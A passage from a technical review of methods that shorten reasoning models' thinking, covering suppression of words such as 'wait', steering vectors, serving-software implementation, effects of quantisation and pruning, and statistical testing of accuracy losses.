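| QwQ-32B | 71.1 → 68.9 (−26%) | 94.2 → 94.2 (−33%) | 66.4 → 67.0 (−29%) |

The paper highlights the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which used 28.7% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy, measured over 90 responses to 30 problems. On MATH-500, measured over 1,500 responses, the same model's accuracy fell by 3.7 points, which is too much to be noise. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B did better, using 20–33% fewer tokens with no clear loss of accuracy on any of the three benchmarks.

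With CGRS, Qwen3-32B lost 7.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, about as much as under NoWait's unconditional ban. The certainty score may be a poor measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions. A model with no preference among four options has an entropy of ln 4, which gives a score of 0.88, so even a very slight preference brings it close to the threshold. But five of the other six models scored slightly higher on this benchmark with CGRS, so this can't be the whole explanation.

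The best evidence that the condition matters comes from a comparison with fixed values of p, using the distilled 7B model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023:

| Suppression probability | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 5,861 |
| 0.25 | 81.7 | 3,729 |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 3,266 |
| 1 | 76.7 | 2,373 |
| Set by certainty | 88.3 | 3,406 |

CGRS got 10 more of the 120 responses right than suppression with a fixed probability of p = 0.5, at about the same response length. The test is small, but accuracy falls steadily as the fixed probability rises, so the advantage is probably real.

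### The cost of asking

Huang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the tentative answers take, but a rough estimate is possible. The traces that Yan and colleagues studied had a paragraph break about every 40 tokens. At that rate, a 7,600-token response, the average for the distilled 7B model on AIME 2024 with CGRS, needs about 190 tentative answers. If each takes 5 tokens, the model writes about 950 extra tokens, or nearly a third of the 3,065 that CGRS saved.

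Asking for tentative answers also causes delay. A reflective word usually comes right after the paragraph break, so the software must wait for the tentative answer before it generates the next token. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) timed DEER, an earlier method that also asks for tentative answers but ends the thinking when the model is confident in one. DEER cut responses on MATH-500 from 4,480 tokens to 2,601, but the time per response rose from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. They blame the slowdown partly on DEER's software, which makes every response in a batch wait for the slowest, so a better implementation of CGRS could avoid some of the delay.

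Xiang and colleagues also object that models are often confident in wrong answers. When they made DEER rely on confidence alone, it had the lowest accuracy of the three versions they tried. Tentative answers are also hard to extract in open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, which have no short final answer.

*CALM* (2026) measures confidence by agreement between tentative answers instead of entropy, and blocks "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" once several answers in a row are identical. This avoids the problem with the vocabulary size, but a model can also repeat a wrong answer, and the tentative answers still use tokens. Suppressing only "wait" produced most of the saving, with an average of 3,042 tokens against 2,843 for all three words and almost the same accuracy.

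### Blocking "wait" where it is unlikely

The probability of "wait" takes less computation to use as a signal, because the model already calculates it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that merely confirm what came before. They used a 72-billion-parameter model to identify these in 500 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its labels agreed with manual ones 80.6% of the time. The first word of a confirming reflection, such as "Wait", had a lower probability on average than the first word of other reflections.

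The rule sets the probability of "wait" to zero when it is below a threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The two distributions overlap, but a threshold of about 0.3 seemed to remove mainly confirming reflections.

Blocking "wait" only where it is unlikely can still remove many occurrences, because the word is unlikely at far more positions than it is likely, and the rare cases add up. In the earlier example with 1,000 positions, half of the 18 expected "waits" came from positions where the word had a probability of only 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 removes those nine and keeps the other nine. A logit penalty of 3 would also have cut the probability at the likely positions, from 0.9 to 0.31.

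The rule should also remove the "waits" that the model needs least. When Liu and colleagues restarted the model just before a confirming reflection, it sometimes reflected again and sometimes continued with "So" or "Therefore". A model that has detected a real mistake should be less likely to continue without reflecting. Zhuang and colleagues found similar variation when they restarted a model at places their keywords had flagged.

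Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives the average change in length, then in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −6.5%, +0.3 | −15.5%, −1.8 | −18.7%, −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.7%, +1.5 | −14.3%, +0.7 | −17.2%, −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.6%, +0.7 | −11.1%, 0.0 | −12.2%, −1.0 |
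| QwQ-32B | −2.6%, 0.0 | −9.1%, −0.1 | −9.6%, −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.7%, −0.2 | −5.7%, +0.4 | −8.4%, −0.6 |

Liu and colleagues highlight reductions of 8.4% to 18.7% in the length of the five models' thinking, using thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, the rule blocks nearly every "wait", and all five models lost a little accuracy. At 0.3, where the explanation about confirming reflections fits best, accuracy held up, but thinking was only 0.6–6.5% shorter. Removing unlikely "waits" therefore seems safe but eliminates only a small part of the unnecessary thinking.

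An appendix to the paper suggests that a constant penalty works at least as well. On the 1.5B model, subtracting 1 from the logit of "wait" throughout the response saved 12.2% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. The threshold of 0.3 saved about half as much at the same accuracy. This result comes from one small model, so it isn't conclusive, but a constant penalty is the obvious baseline for any threshold rule.

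Adding words to the list helped more than raising the threshold. With "but" and "alternatively" included and a threshold of 0.5, the 1.5B model used 31% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. The rule also didn't reduce Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which both NoWait and CGRS had lowered by several points. Even at a threshold of 0.9, accuracy went from 67.7% to 68.0%, though the rule saved only 6% of the tokens.

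The rule's main weakness is that it can fail to stop loops. Liu and colleagues show a trace in which the model repeatedly confirms the same answer, and the probability of the opening word rises with each repetition. Once that probability passes the threshold, the rule no longer applies, so the most wasteful kind of reflection continues.

### Continuing or switching

In *PathCal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the probability of "wait"-like words with that of words that continue the current line of reasoning. They first tested whether reflective words are interchangeable by subtracting 5 from the logits of different words while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked on AIME 2025. Penalizing all the words at once shortened the reasoning most but greatly reduced accuracy. Penalizing only "wait" saved some tokens and left accuracy close to the original, while penalizing only "but" or "however"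 raised accuracy. The test used only 30 problems, so the ranking of individual words could easily change in another run.

A second experiment is more informative. Jiang and colleagues took partial reasoning traces, estimated the chance that each would lead to a correct answer, and then forced the next word to be either "So" or "But". This table gives the success rate after "So" minus the success rate after "But", in percentage points:

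| Chance of success before the forced word | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | −3.0 | −5.6 | +1.1 |
| Between 25% and 75% | +7.1 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 75% or more | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.9 |

When the model was already likely to succeed, the choice of word changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. This supports the idea behind CGRS, that suppressing reflection is safe when the reasoning is likely to reach a correct answer. Such cases are harder to recognize without the answer key that Jiang and colleagues used.

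Their own method, PathCal, intervenes where the model is undecided. At each token it adds up the probabilities of continuing words such as "so" and "therefore" to get C, and those of switching words such as "but", "however" and "alternatively", with some weighting, to get B. If C and B together are large enough to matter, it computes

g = 4CB / (C + B)²,

which is close to 1 when the two are balanced and close to 0 when one dominates. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The strength of the intervention is then

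α = α₀ · g · min(max(B − C + γ, 0) / τ, 1),

where α₀ is the maximum strength, γ sets how early the method reacts to switching words, and τ sets how quickly the strength grows. PathCal raises the logits of continuing words and lowers those of switching words in proportion to α.

If "so" has a 30% probability and "but" has 50%, g is 0.94 and the push can be strong. If "so" has 2% and "but" has 90%, g is 0.09, so the model can switch almost freely. Like the threshold rule, PathCal interferes little with a correction the model strongly prefers.

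Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same or improved on six benchmarks, usually with shorter responses, and that the gains were largest on AIME-style problems. But the forced-word experiment gives only mixed support for favoring "so" in undecided cases. "So" was better by 6 to 7 points on two benchmarks, while "but" was better by 10 points on the third. The experiment shows that the choice of word matters most in undecided cases, but it doesn't establish which word is better. PathCal also has ten settings besides the word weights, which makes it hard to tune on small benchmarks.

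*DyCon* (2026) adjusts the logits of reflective words according to a running estimate of the problem's difficulty. It works with a general word list, though an automated search for words suited to each model may improve its control.

### Steering back and forth

The same idea applies to steering vectors. *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReBalance, which changes both the strength and the direction of steering as the model's confidence changes. ReBalance treats strongly fluctuating confidence as a sign of overthinking and steers towards shorter reasoning. When confidence stays high, it steers towards more exploration, because it treats persistently high confidence as a sign of underthinking.

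When a model's confidence stays high, CGRS suppresses reflection, but ReBalance may encourage it. Either response can be right, since the model may be confident because it has finished or because it has overlooked something, and its confidence alone doesn't show which.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* addresses over-correction by defining where the activations should be instead of which way to push them. The researchers gave 300 mathematics problems and their correct answers to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and asked it for concise solutions. They also collected its ordinary reasoning on the same problems. At paragraph breaks, the activations from the concise solutions formed a compact cluster, and those from ordinary reasoning spread out around it.

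They then reduced the activations to between 10 and 16 dimensions and drew eight flat boundaries around the compact cluster. While the model runs, the method checks its activation at each paragraph break. Only if the activation is outside the boundaries does the method move it to the nearest point inside, leaving all the other dimensions unchanged.

In the earlier example with two numbers, activations before ordinary steps had a first number of at most 3. If 3 is the boundary, an activation of (5, 2) moves to (3, 2). An activation of (2, 2) doesn't change, whereas the fixed vector moved it to (−1, 1).

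The paper compares this projection with ReBalance and with SEAL's fixed vector. These are the results on MATH-500, with accuracy in percent and the change in length:

| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | ReBalance | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.1 | 82.4 (−23%) | 83.0 (−17%) | 83.2 (−34%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6 | 90.6 (−22%) | 92.1 (−7%) | 92.2 (−29%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 94.6 (−12%) | 95.2 (−10%) | 95.8 (−23%) |
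| Qwen3-14B | 96.2 | 95.4 (−17%) | 95.4 (−7%) | 96.8 (−23%) |

The methods differ in length by more than noise would explain, though most of the differences in accuracy could be noise. Projection saved the most tokens on every model, and ReBalance saved fewer than the fixed vector. The researchers ran the other methods at their default settings, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The clearest sign of over-correction is on AIME 2025, where SEAL lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 67.1% to 61.7%, while ReBalance raised it to 71.0% and projection to 70.4%. But SEAL raised the three smaller models' accuracy on the same test. Projection's largest gain, from 26.9% to 39.0% for the distilled 7B model, is probably partly due to a length limit. The unmodified 7B model scored over 10 points higher in both tests of bans than it did here, where even a prompt asking for concise reasoning raised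 its score to 33.8%.

Projection may also remove the search for an approach, because the target region comes from solutions that the model wrote when it already knew the answer, and these leave out the search as well as the re-checks. Accuracy on coding and science questions didn't fall in the paper's tests, which suggests that the model can still search. ReBalance, by contrast, lost 0.6 to 3.9 points on code across the four models.

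### Stopping at a reflective word

Xiang and colleagues' DTSR method uses reflective words such as "wait" as cues to test whether the model should stop thinking, rather than suppressing them. When one appears at least 64 tokens after the last test, DTSR gives the same model the question and the reasoning so far in a separate prompt and has it score, from 0 to 100, whether the reasoning is sufficient. A score of 100 ends the thinking phase.

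On three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, DTSR shortened responses by 28.9–34.9% and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. In the same tests, NoWait shortened responses by 20–26% and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points. DTSR also reduced the time per response on MATH-500 from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds, and it doesn't rely on testing a short final answer.

Wrongly stopping a model's thinking is harder to recover from than wrongly suppressing its reflective words, because a model that can't write "wait" for a few paragraphs can keep calculating and may find its mistake. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, DEER's early stopping lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 5.7 points on average, while CGRS did not lower it. DTSR also runs its tests when the model writes reflective words, so combining it with a ban on those words would remove its triggers.

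## Obstacles in deployment: access, tokens, serving software and compressed models

The researchers behind almost all of these experiments ran the models on their own machines and could change anything inside them. Other users depend on how much access they have:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| An effort setting | No control over particular words or activations |
| A fixed logit bias sent with each request | A ban or a constant penalty on single tokens |
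| Custom code that runs on the logits at every step | Penalties with windows, schedules or conditions |
| The model's layers | Steering |

### Commercial interfaces

OpenAI's reasoning models seem to belong in the first row. A logit bias adds a chosen number to the logit of each listed token. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, listed logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models in July 2025, along with temperature, top-p and token probabilities. In August 2025, the same list appeared on a Microsoft page that also covered GPT-5. If the interface rejects a logit bias, users can't apply one to the hidden thinking. Without token probabilities, they also can't use a rule that depends on how likely "wait" is.

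The restrictions may have changed since then, but some were still in place in June 2026. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.openai_reasoning* documents code that removes temperature and stop sequences from requests to the o-series and to GPT-5 and later, because most of these models reject them. A single request shows whether a model accepts a logit bias, but not whether the bias affects the hidden thinking. That can be tested by comparing the number of thinking tokens billed with and without the bias. Raising the logit of "wait" makes a better test than lowering it, because raising it lengthens thinking far more than lowering it shortens it.

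OpenAI offers a reasoning effort setting instead of token-level control. In May 2026, the setting had seven values, including "none", "minimal" and "low". Google has a similar setting. In a post on Google's developer forum, *reasoning_effort*, a user quotes an error message from Gemini 3 Flash that lists the valid values as high, medium, low and none. These settings change how much a model thinks, but they don't let the user remove only the re-checks.

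Companies that host open-weight models are often more permissive. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that major serving software and hosted interfaces document a logit bias setting. The constant penalty that Lotfi and colleagues tested is a fixed logit bias, so it should work on such a service without custom code.

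A fixed bias can't tell a useful "wait" from a useless one, and the mathematics in the paper shows how much this matters. Cohen and colleagues prove that the average reward rises by at least

(V/R)·(1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R·ε·√(T/8),

where R is the range of the reward, V is its average variance for a given question, τ is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour, and T is the length of the response. The important quantity is ε, which measures how much the ideal correction to the logits varies from place to place. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, R is 1 and V is at most 0.25, so the first term is below 0.25. For a response of 8,000 tokens, the second term is about 32ε, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 0.008. The ideal correction for "wait" surely varies more than that, since the word is useful after a mistake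 and useless after a finished solution. A fixed bias can still help in practice, but for long reasoning there is no guarantee.

A fixed bias also applies to the final answer, where "but" and "however" may be needed. If the host lets the user send raw text for the model to continue, the user can avoid this by splitting generation into two requests. The first request applies the bias and stops at the marker that ends the thinking phase. The second sends back all the text so far and omits the bias, and the model then writes the answer.

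### Adding a penalty to the serving software

Adding a penalty is easy in Hugging Face Transformers, a library that many researchers use. Its generation function accepts "logits processors", small pieces of code that take the tokens so far and the logits for the next token and return modified logits.

vLLM, a popular program for serving many users at once, has the same concept but a more complicated interface. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, in the version of November 2026, the program loads processors only when it starts, so one can't add a processor for a single request. A request can carry its own settings, though, such as the value of α. The processor receives a table of logits for the whole batch, with one row per prediction and one column per token in the vocabulary. The rows change order at every step, so the processor has to look up which request each row belongs to.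 In outline:

```
at start-up:
    listed = IDs of "Wait", " Wait", "wait", " wait", ...

when a request enters slot s:
    alpha[s] = the request's own alpha, or 0 if it has none

at every step, for each row r of the logits:
    s    = the slot that row r belongs to
    text = prompt and response of s up to row r
    if alpha[s] > 0 and thinking(text):
        logits[r, listed] -= alpha[s]

thinking(text):
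    return last opening marker comes after last closing marker
```

The second step must set alpha[s] even for requests without a penalty. vLLM reuses slots and doesn't notify the processor when a request ends, so a new request could otherwise inherit the previous request's penalty. Looping over the rows and searching the whole text at every step would be slow, so production code can store one thinking flag per slot and update it as new tokens arrive.

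Code like this needs maintenance because vLLM's interface changes. In August 2026, vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* still described a different interface, in which each row was one request and the processor had to track requests as they joined, left or moved within the batch. The November version says that vLLM rejects any processor not built on the new interface and that more changes may follow. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes a simpler interface in Dynamo, which passes a processor's changes on to vLLM and may protect users from some of the changes to vLLM's interface.

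### Recognizing the thinking phase

The outline compares markers in the same way as vLLM's code for limiting the length of thinking. That code searches the prompt as well as the response, because many models' prompt templates already contain the opening marker. It also handles markers of several tokens. If a template switches thinking off by inserting an empty thinking phase, the closing marker comes last, so the penalty correctly stays off.

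The comparison fails for models that never write an opening marker. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo lists model families that start thinking with the first token of the response. A processor that switches on only after an opening marker would stay off for these models, without raising an error. The code should instead treat the start of their response as the opening marker.

vLLM has a setting for the text that opens and closes the thinking phase, and works out the token IDs itself. It also returns the thinking in a separate field, as vLLM's documentation on reasoning outputs explains. Counting "wait" in each field is a quick way to check that the penalty reduces the word in the thinking but not in the answer. This matters most for code, where a ban on "wait" could prevent the model from writing an ordinary function call such as `process.wait()`.

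### Speculative decoding

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. vLLM applies logits processors to the large model's logits before accepting or rejecting the proposed tokens, so the penalty still has its full effect on the text.

This slows generation somewhat. In the pen example, a penalty of 3 lowered the probability of "Wait" from 67% to 9%. If the draft model still proposes "Wait" 67% of the time, the standard rule accepts the proposal with probability 0.09/0.67, or about 13%. Each rejection also discards the draft tokens that follow. The overall slowdown is probably small because reflective words make up a small share of all tokens.

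A request has one row per draft token during these checks, and the rows can fall on both sides of the closing marker. The outline handles this by testing the text up to each row. A processor that applied a single flag to all of a request's rows could penalise the first words of the answer. Such mistakes are easy to make. According to the vLLM 0.21.0 release notes, speculative decoding "now respects" limits on thinking, which implies that it previously didn't.

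vLLM copies the original logits before the processors run and reports token probabilities from that copy unless the user asks for the processed ones. Someone who checks the reported probability of "Wait" will therefore see no change and may wrongly conclude that the penalty isn't working.

### Adding a steering vector

Steering requires code that runs in the middle of the model. PyTorch, the framework underneath Transformers, lets users attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and can replace that layer's output. For a direction d that points towards reflection, applied only at blank lines:

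```
strength = -0.5

before each pass through the model:
    ids = the input tokens     # the whole prompt first, then new tokens

after layer 14, with output h:
    for each position i:
        if ids[i] ends with a blank line and i is in the thinking phase:
            h[i] = h[i] + strength * d
    return h
```

The hook needs the token IDs because the activations alone don't show where the blank lines are. A blank line can also share a token with the punctuation before it. Lotfi and colleagues list a token that combines a closing bracket with a blank line, and a full stop often combines with one too. The hook should look for every token that ends in a blank line, or it will miss many of the boundaries.

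Hooks are harder to use in vLLM than in Transformers. vLLM normally records the operations of a generation step and replays them to save time, which skips any Python code in a hook. Users can turn this off, which slows generation, or write the steering into the model's own code. vLLM can also reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same text. A steered request and an unsteered one must not share these results, because the stored results contain the effect of the steering.

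With speculative decoding, the steering hook has to handle several positions in one pass. Steering the large model doesn't affect the draft model, so unless the draft model has its own vector, the large model will probably reject more of the tokens it proposes.

### Lists of tokens

A penalty must target the right token IDs, which differ between model families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained on the same kind of reasoning traces but have different vocabularies. A list of IDs from one would penalise unrelated tokens in the other, without any error message. Storing the words and looking up their IDs each time a model loads is safer.

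Spelling variants can matter as much as the choice of words. The 50 reflective tokens that Lotfi and colleagues penalised all begin with a space. The first word after a blank line normally has no space before it, so a "Wait" that opens a paragraph is a different token that isn't on their list. "Wait" is also most likely to appear at the start of a paragraph. If they used the list as printed, the penalty missed most of the paragraphs that open with "Wait", which may be one reason it saved only 6–10% of the tokens on uncompressed models.

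When a word spans several tokens, the penalty can be applied to all of them or only some. Subtracting α from each of three tokens makes the word about as unlikely as subtracting 3α from a single token would, and penalizing the first token also affects other words that begin with it. Subtracting α only from the last token, which is where Yu and colleagues applied their ban, avoids both problems.

A list of banned English words does little when a model thinks in another language, and translating the list can block unrelated words. In Chinese, the character 等 can mean "wait", but it is also the first character of 等于, "equals". If the vocabulary splits 等于 into two tokens, a ban on 等 would stop the model from writing 等于. A steering vector needs no word list while it runs, but researchers have mostly built these vectors from English traces, so it is unclear how well they work in other languages.

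### Quantised models

Many people quantise models to save memory, storing the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits. Lotfi and colleagues found that strong quantisation makes reasoning models less accurate and often makes them think longer. The effect was greatest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With AWQ, a common quantisation method, at 3 bits per weight instead of 16, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average response grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

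They then applied their penalty. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with accuracy in percent and length in thousands of tokens:

| Model | 16-bit | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5 (11.2) | 29.0 (28.0) | 35.2 (21.6) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5 (9.0) | 57.3 (11.0) | 57.5 (9.9) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3 (9.6) | 46.8 (10.1) | 47.6 (9.0) |
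| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7 (8.5) | 66.7 (9.7) | 67.4 (9.2) |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 (9.9) | 72.9 (10.5) | 73.7 (9.5) |

For the four larger models, the penalty undid at least part of the increase in length but recovered less than a point of accuracy. Even this overstates the benefit, because the table uses the best of eight penalty strengths for each model. The paper's headline saving of 12–23% comes only from tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per weight, a more common choice, the penalty saved 5–9% on the larger models, about the same as without quantisation.

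Lotfi and colleagues trace the longer thinking to places where the model was already undecided about the next word. Quantisation changes the model's predictions most at these places, and reflective words are two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates there. A small error in the weights can then be enough to make the model choose "Wait". They also had GPT-5 classify the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mistakes on MATH-500. With 3-bit AWQ, the number of mistakes in which the model found the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139, and the penalty cut it to 58.

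But all other mistakes also rose, from 53 to 126, and the penalty didn't reduce them. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that quantised models fail because "they cannot stop thinking", not because they cannot think, since they fail in both ways.

The paper's control experiments are weaker than they look. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, but the random list contains words like "goalie" and "preseason", which a model solving equations would hardly ever write. Penalising the 50 tokens that quantisation affected least made the thinking up to 41% longer. That list includes the marker that ends the thinking phase, so one would expect the penalty to lengthen thinking.

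Steering vectors seem to survive quantisation well. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. They built a new vector for each version, and its cosine similarity to the 16-bit vector was at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits. They didn't apply the 16-bit vectors to the quantised models, but doing so would probably work because the directions are so similar. The strength needed for a given effect on sentiment varied from 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit value, so it needs rechecking after quantisation.

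Bhandari and Wade also steered the length of the models' reasoning. Making responses longer worked gradually at first. At every precision, making them shorter worked only up to a reduction of 12% to 30%, depending on the model, after which the models suddenly produced empty responses. The safe limit for shortening was a steering strength of −4 for Mistral and −200 for Gemma, a 50-fold difference, but Gemma's activations are also about 39 times as large as Mistral's. Measured as a share of the typical activation's size, the safe limits were 15% for Qwen, 38% for Mistral, 50% for Gemma and 64% for Llama, only about a fourfold difference.

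These were ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, and the unsteered Qwen model wrote only about 200 tokens per response, which leaves few re-checks to remove. Yan and colleagues shortened the thinking of reasoning models by more than 30% in several tests without a collapse, so the limit is probably higher for reasoning models. Empty responses are still worth watching for as the strength increases.

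Quantisation can also reduce accuracy more than steering does. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering. A test of a steered, quantised model therefore needs the unsteered, quantised model as its baseline, so that accuracy lost to quantisation is not attributed to the steering vector.

### Pruned models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) showed that pruned reasoning models often fail because they never finish. On harder MATH-500 problems that the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved, increasing the share of zero weights from 50% to 60% raised unfinished responses from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong ones rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about two fifths of the unfinished responses on MATH-500 already contained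 the correct answer, typically within the first 2,100 tokens. Quadrupling the token limit hardly helped, because the models were mostly repeating themselves.

This looks like an ideal case for suppressing reflection, so Nguyen and colleagues tried SEAL's vector. They compared it with their own method, TGAS, which aims at finishing. For TGAS, they let a pruned model continue many times from a point where it already had enough to answer. The vector is the average activation in continuations that finished minus the average in those that didn't. Average accuracy over two mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, in percent:

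| Model and share of zero weights | Original model | Pruned | With SEAL | With TGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, 10% | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, 50% | 52.0 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 50% | 58.4 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 60% | 58.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 50% | 71.9 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 60% | 71.9 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

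SEAL usually helped more responses to finish, but accuracy rose clearly only for the 14-billion-parameter model. TGAS did better in all six cases, though many of the differences on single benchmarks are within the noise. Its vector points in a rather different direction from SEAL's, but it also reduced how often the 7-billion-parameter model opened paragraphs with words like "wait", from 12.3 to 5.8 times per 1,000 tokens at 60% pruning. In a model that loops, many of these words may appear because the model is failing to finish, so a vector that helps it finish would also remove them.

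Neither vector repairs a heavily pruned model. At 60% pruning, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 27.9 points, and TGAS recovered 3.1 of them.

### Moving a vector to another model

Compression leaves a model's directions largely intact, but further training may alter them. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML workshop, 2026) tested a direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the steering strength from −5 to +5 lowered the share of biased answers from 69% to 31%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture, the same procedure moved the share by at most about 5 points, with no steady trend, at each of the four layers tested. A simple classifier could still detect the bias from the distilled model's activations.

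The result adds to the evidence from the layer tests by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues that a direction one can read in a model can't always be used to steer it.

The vector that Yan and colleagues built from this same distilled model's traces shortened its reasoning considerably, so this result isn't evidence that reflection vectors fail in distilled models. A bias in the final answer may be harder to steer in a reasoning model, which has thousands of tokens in which to reconsider. The steering strengths may also have been too low. Liu and Sreedhar used the same scale in every layer, but activation vectors usually get longer in later layers, so a strength of 5 is relatively weaker there. They say that a calibrated intervention might work.

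Ward and colleagues' base-model vector is more direct evidence on reflection, since it steered the distilled model but not the base model it came from. A direction found in one model can therefore work in a related model even if it doesn't steer the first. After any further training, even a small update, the vector and its strength need testing again on the new model. Building a new vector from a few hundred of that model's own traces usually takes so little work that it is the better choice.

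## Checking the result and comparing the two approaches

Showing that a method shortens thinking "with no loss" requires measuring both tokens and accuracy. The reduction in tokens is usually large enough to measure on a few dozen problems. It is much harder to establish that accuracy hasn't dropped, because a loss of one or two points can matter and most tests are too small to detect it.

### How much noise a score contains

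With NoWait, QwQ-32B gained 1.33 points on AIME 2025, measured over 150 answers (five to each of 30 problems). Treating the answers as independent, the standard error at 67% accuracy is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 150) = 3.8 percentage points,

and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5.4 points. The gain of 1.33 points is a quarter of that, so it shows nothing. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 12.

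In fact, the answers aren't independent, because five answers to the same problem tend to be all right or all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the luck in each answer from the luck in which problems the test happens to contain. With n problems and K answers to each, the standard error is

√((V + W/K) / n),

where V is the variance in success rates between problems and W is the average variance of a single answer to a given problem. In Miller's example, success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For 30 problems and five runs, the standard error is then 6.2 points, compared with 4.1 if one treats all 150 answers as independent. Extra runs reduce only W/K, so no number of them would bring it below 5.3.

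On very small tests, the usual error bars can fail completely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) computed them for 15 AIME problems and found that some had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The width is zero when a model gets every problem right, although a model with a true accuracy of 82% would get all 15 right about one time in 20.

### Comparing the same problems

Most of this noise comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and these largely cancel if both versions of the model answer the same problems. The difference for each problem is the share of right answers with the intervention minus the share without it. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of problems.

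In Miller's example, the difference between two AIME scores has a standard error of 8.8 points when the scores are treated as independent. Pairing the scores by problem reduces this to 4.7 if the intervention leaves every problem's success rate unchanged. The 95% interval still extends 9 points each way, so AIME alone can't support a claim of "no loss". The Python library in *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation from a table of scores per problem.

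Comparing two runs of the unmodified model is a useful check on the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. If the runs appear to differ significantly, the error bars are too narrow or something in the setup has changed.

### Testing for "no worse than"

A small enough test will never find a significant loss, so failing to find one isn't evidence that there is none. A better approach is to choose the largest acceptable loss before the test and then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

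Vitenko set this margin at 2 percentage points for VERS, the steering method based on edited descriptions. On the full GSM8K test, accuracy fell by 0.82 points, with a 95% interval for the change from −1.42 to −0.21. VERS passed because the whole interval is above −2, but the interval is also entirely below zero, which shows that the loss is real. On MATH-500, the interval ran from −4.40 to −1.70, so VERS failed. With 500 problems and four answers to each, that interval extends about 1.35 points on either side of the estimate. A method with no true loss would pass a test of this size about five times in six.

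Hu and colleagues tested Reflection Steering for equivalence, meaning an accuracy change of less than 1 point in either direction. To pass, the 90% interval for the change had to lie between −1 and +1. Qwen3-30B-A3B passed on MATH-500, with an interval from −0.60 to +0.33, and failed on GPQA-Diamond, with an interval from −4.38 to +1.18. But they had chosen the steering strength after seeing results on these tests. They then fixed the whole procedure and ran it on 500 fresh problems, which makes this test more trustworthy. Steering saved 21.0% of the thinking tokens, well above their 10% target, but missed the 1-point criterion because the data could not rule out an accuracy loss of up to 1.69 points.

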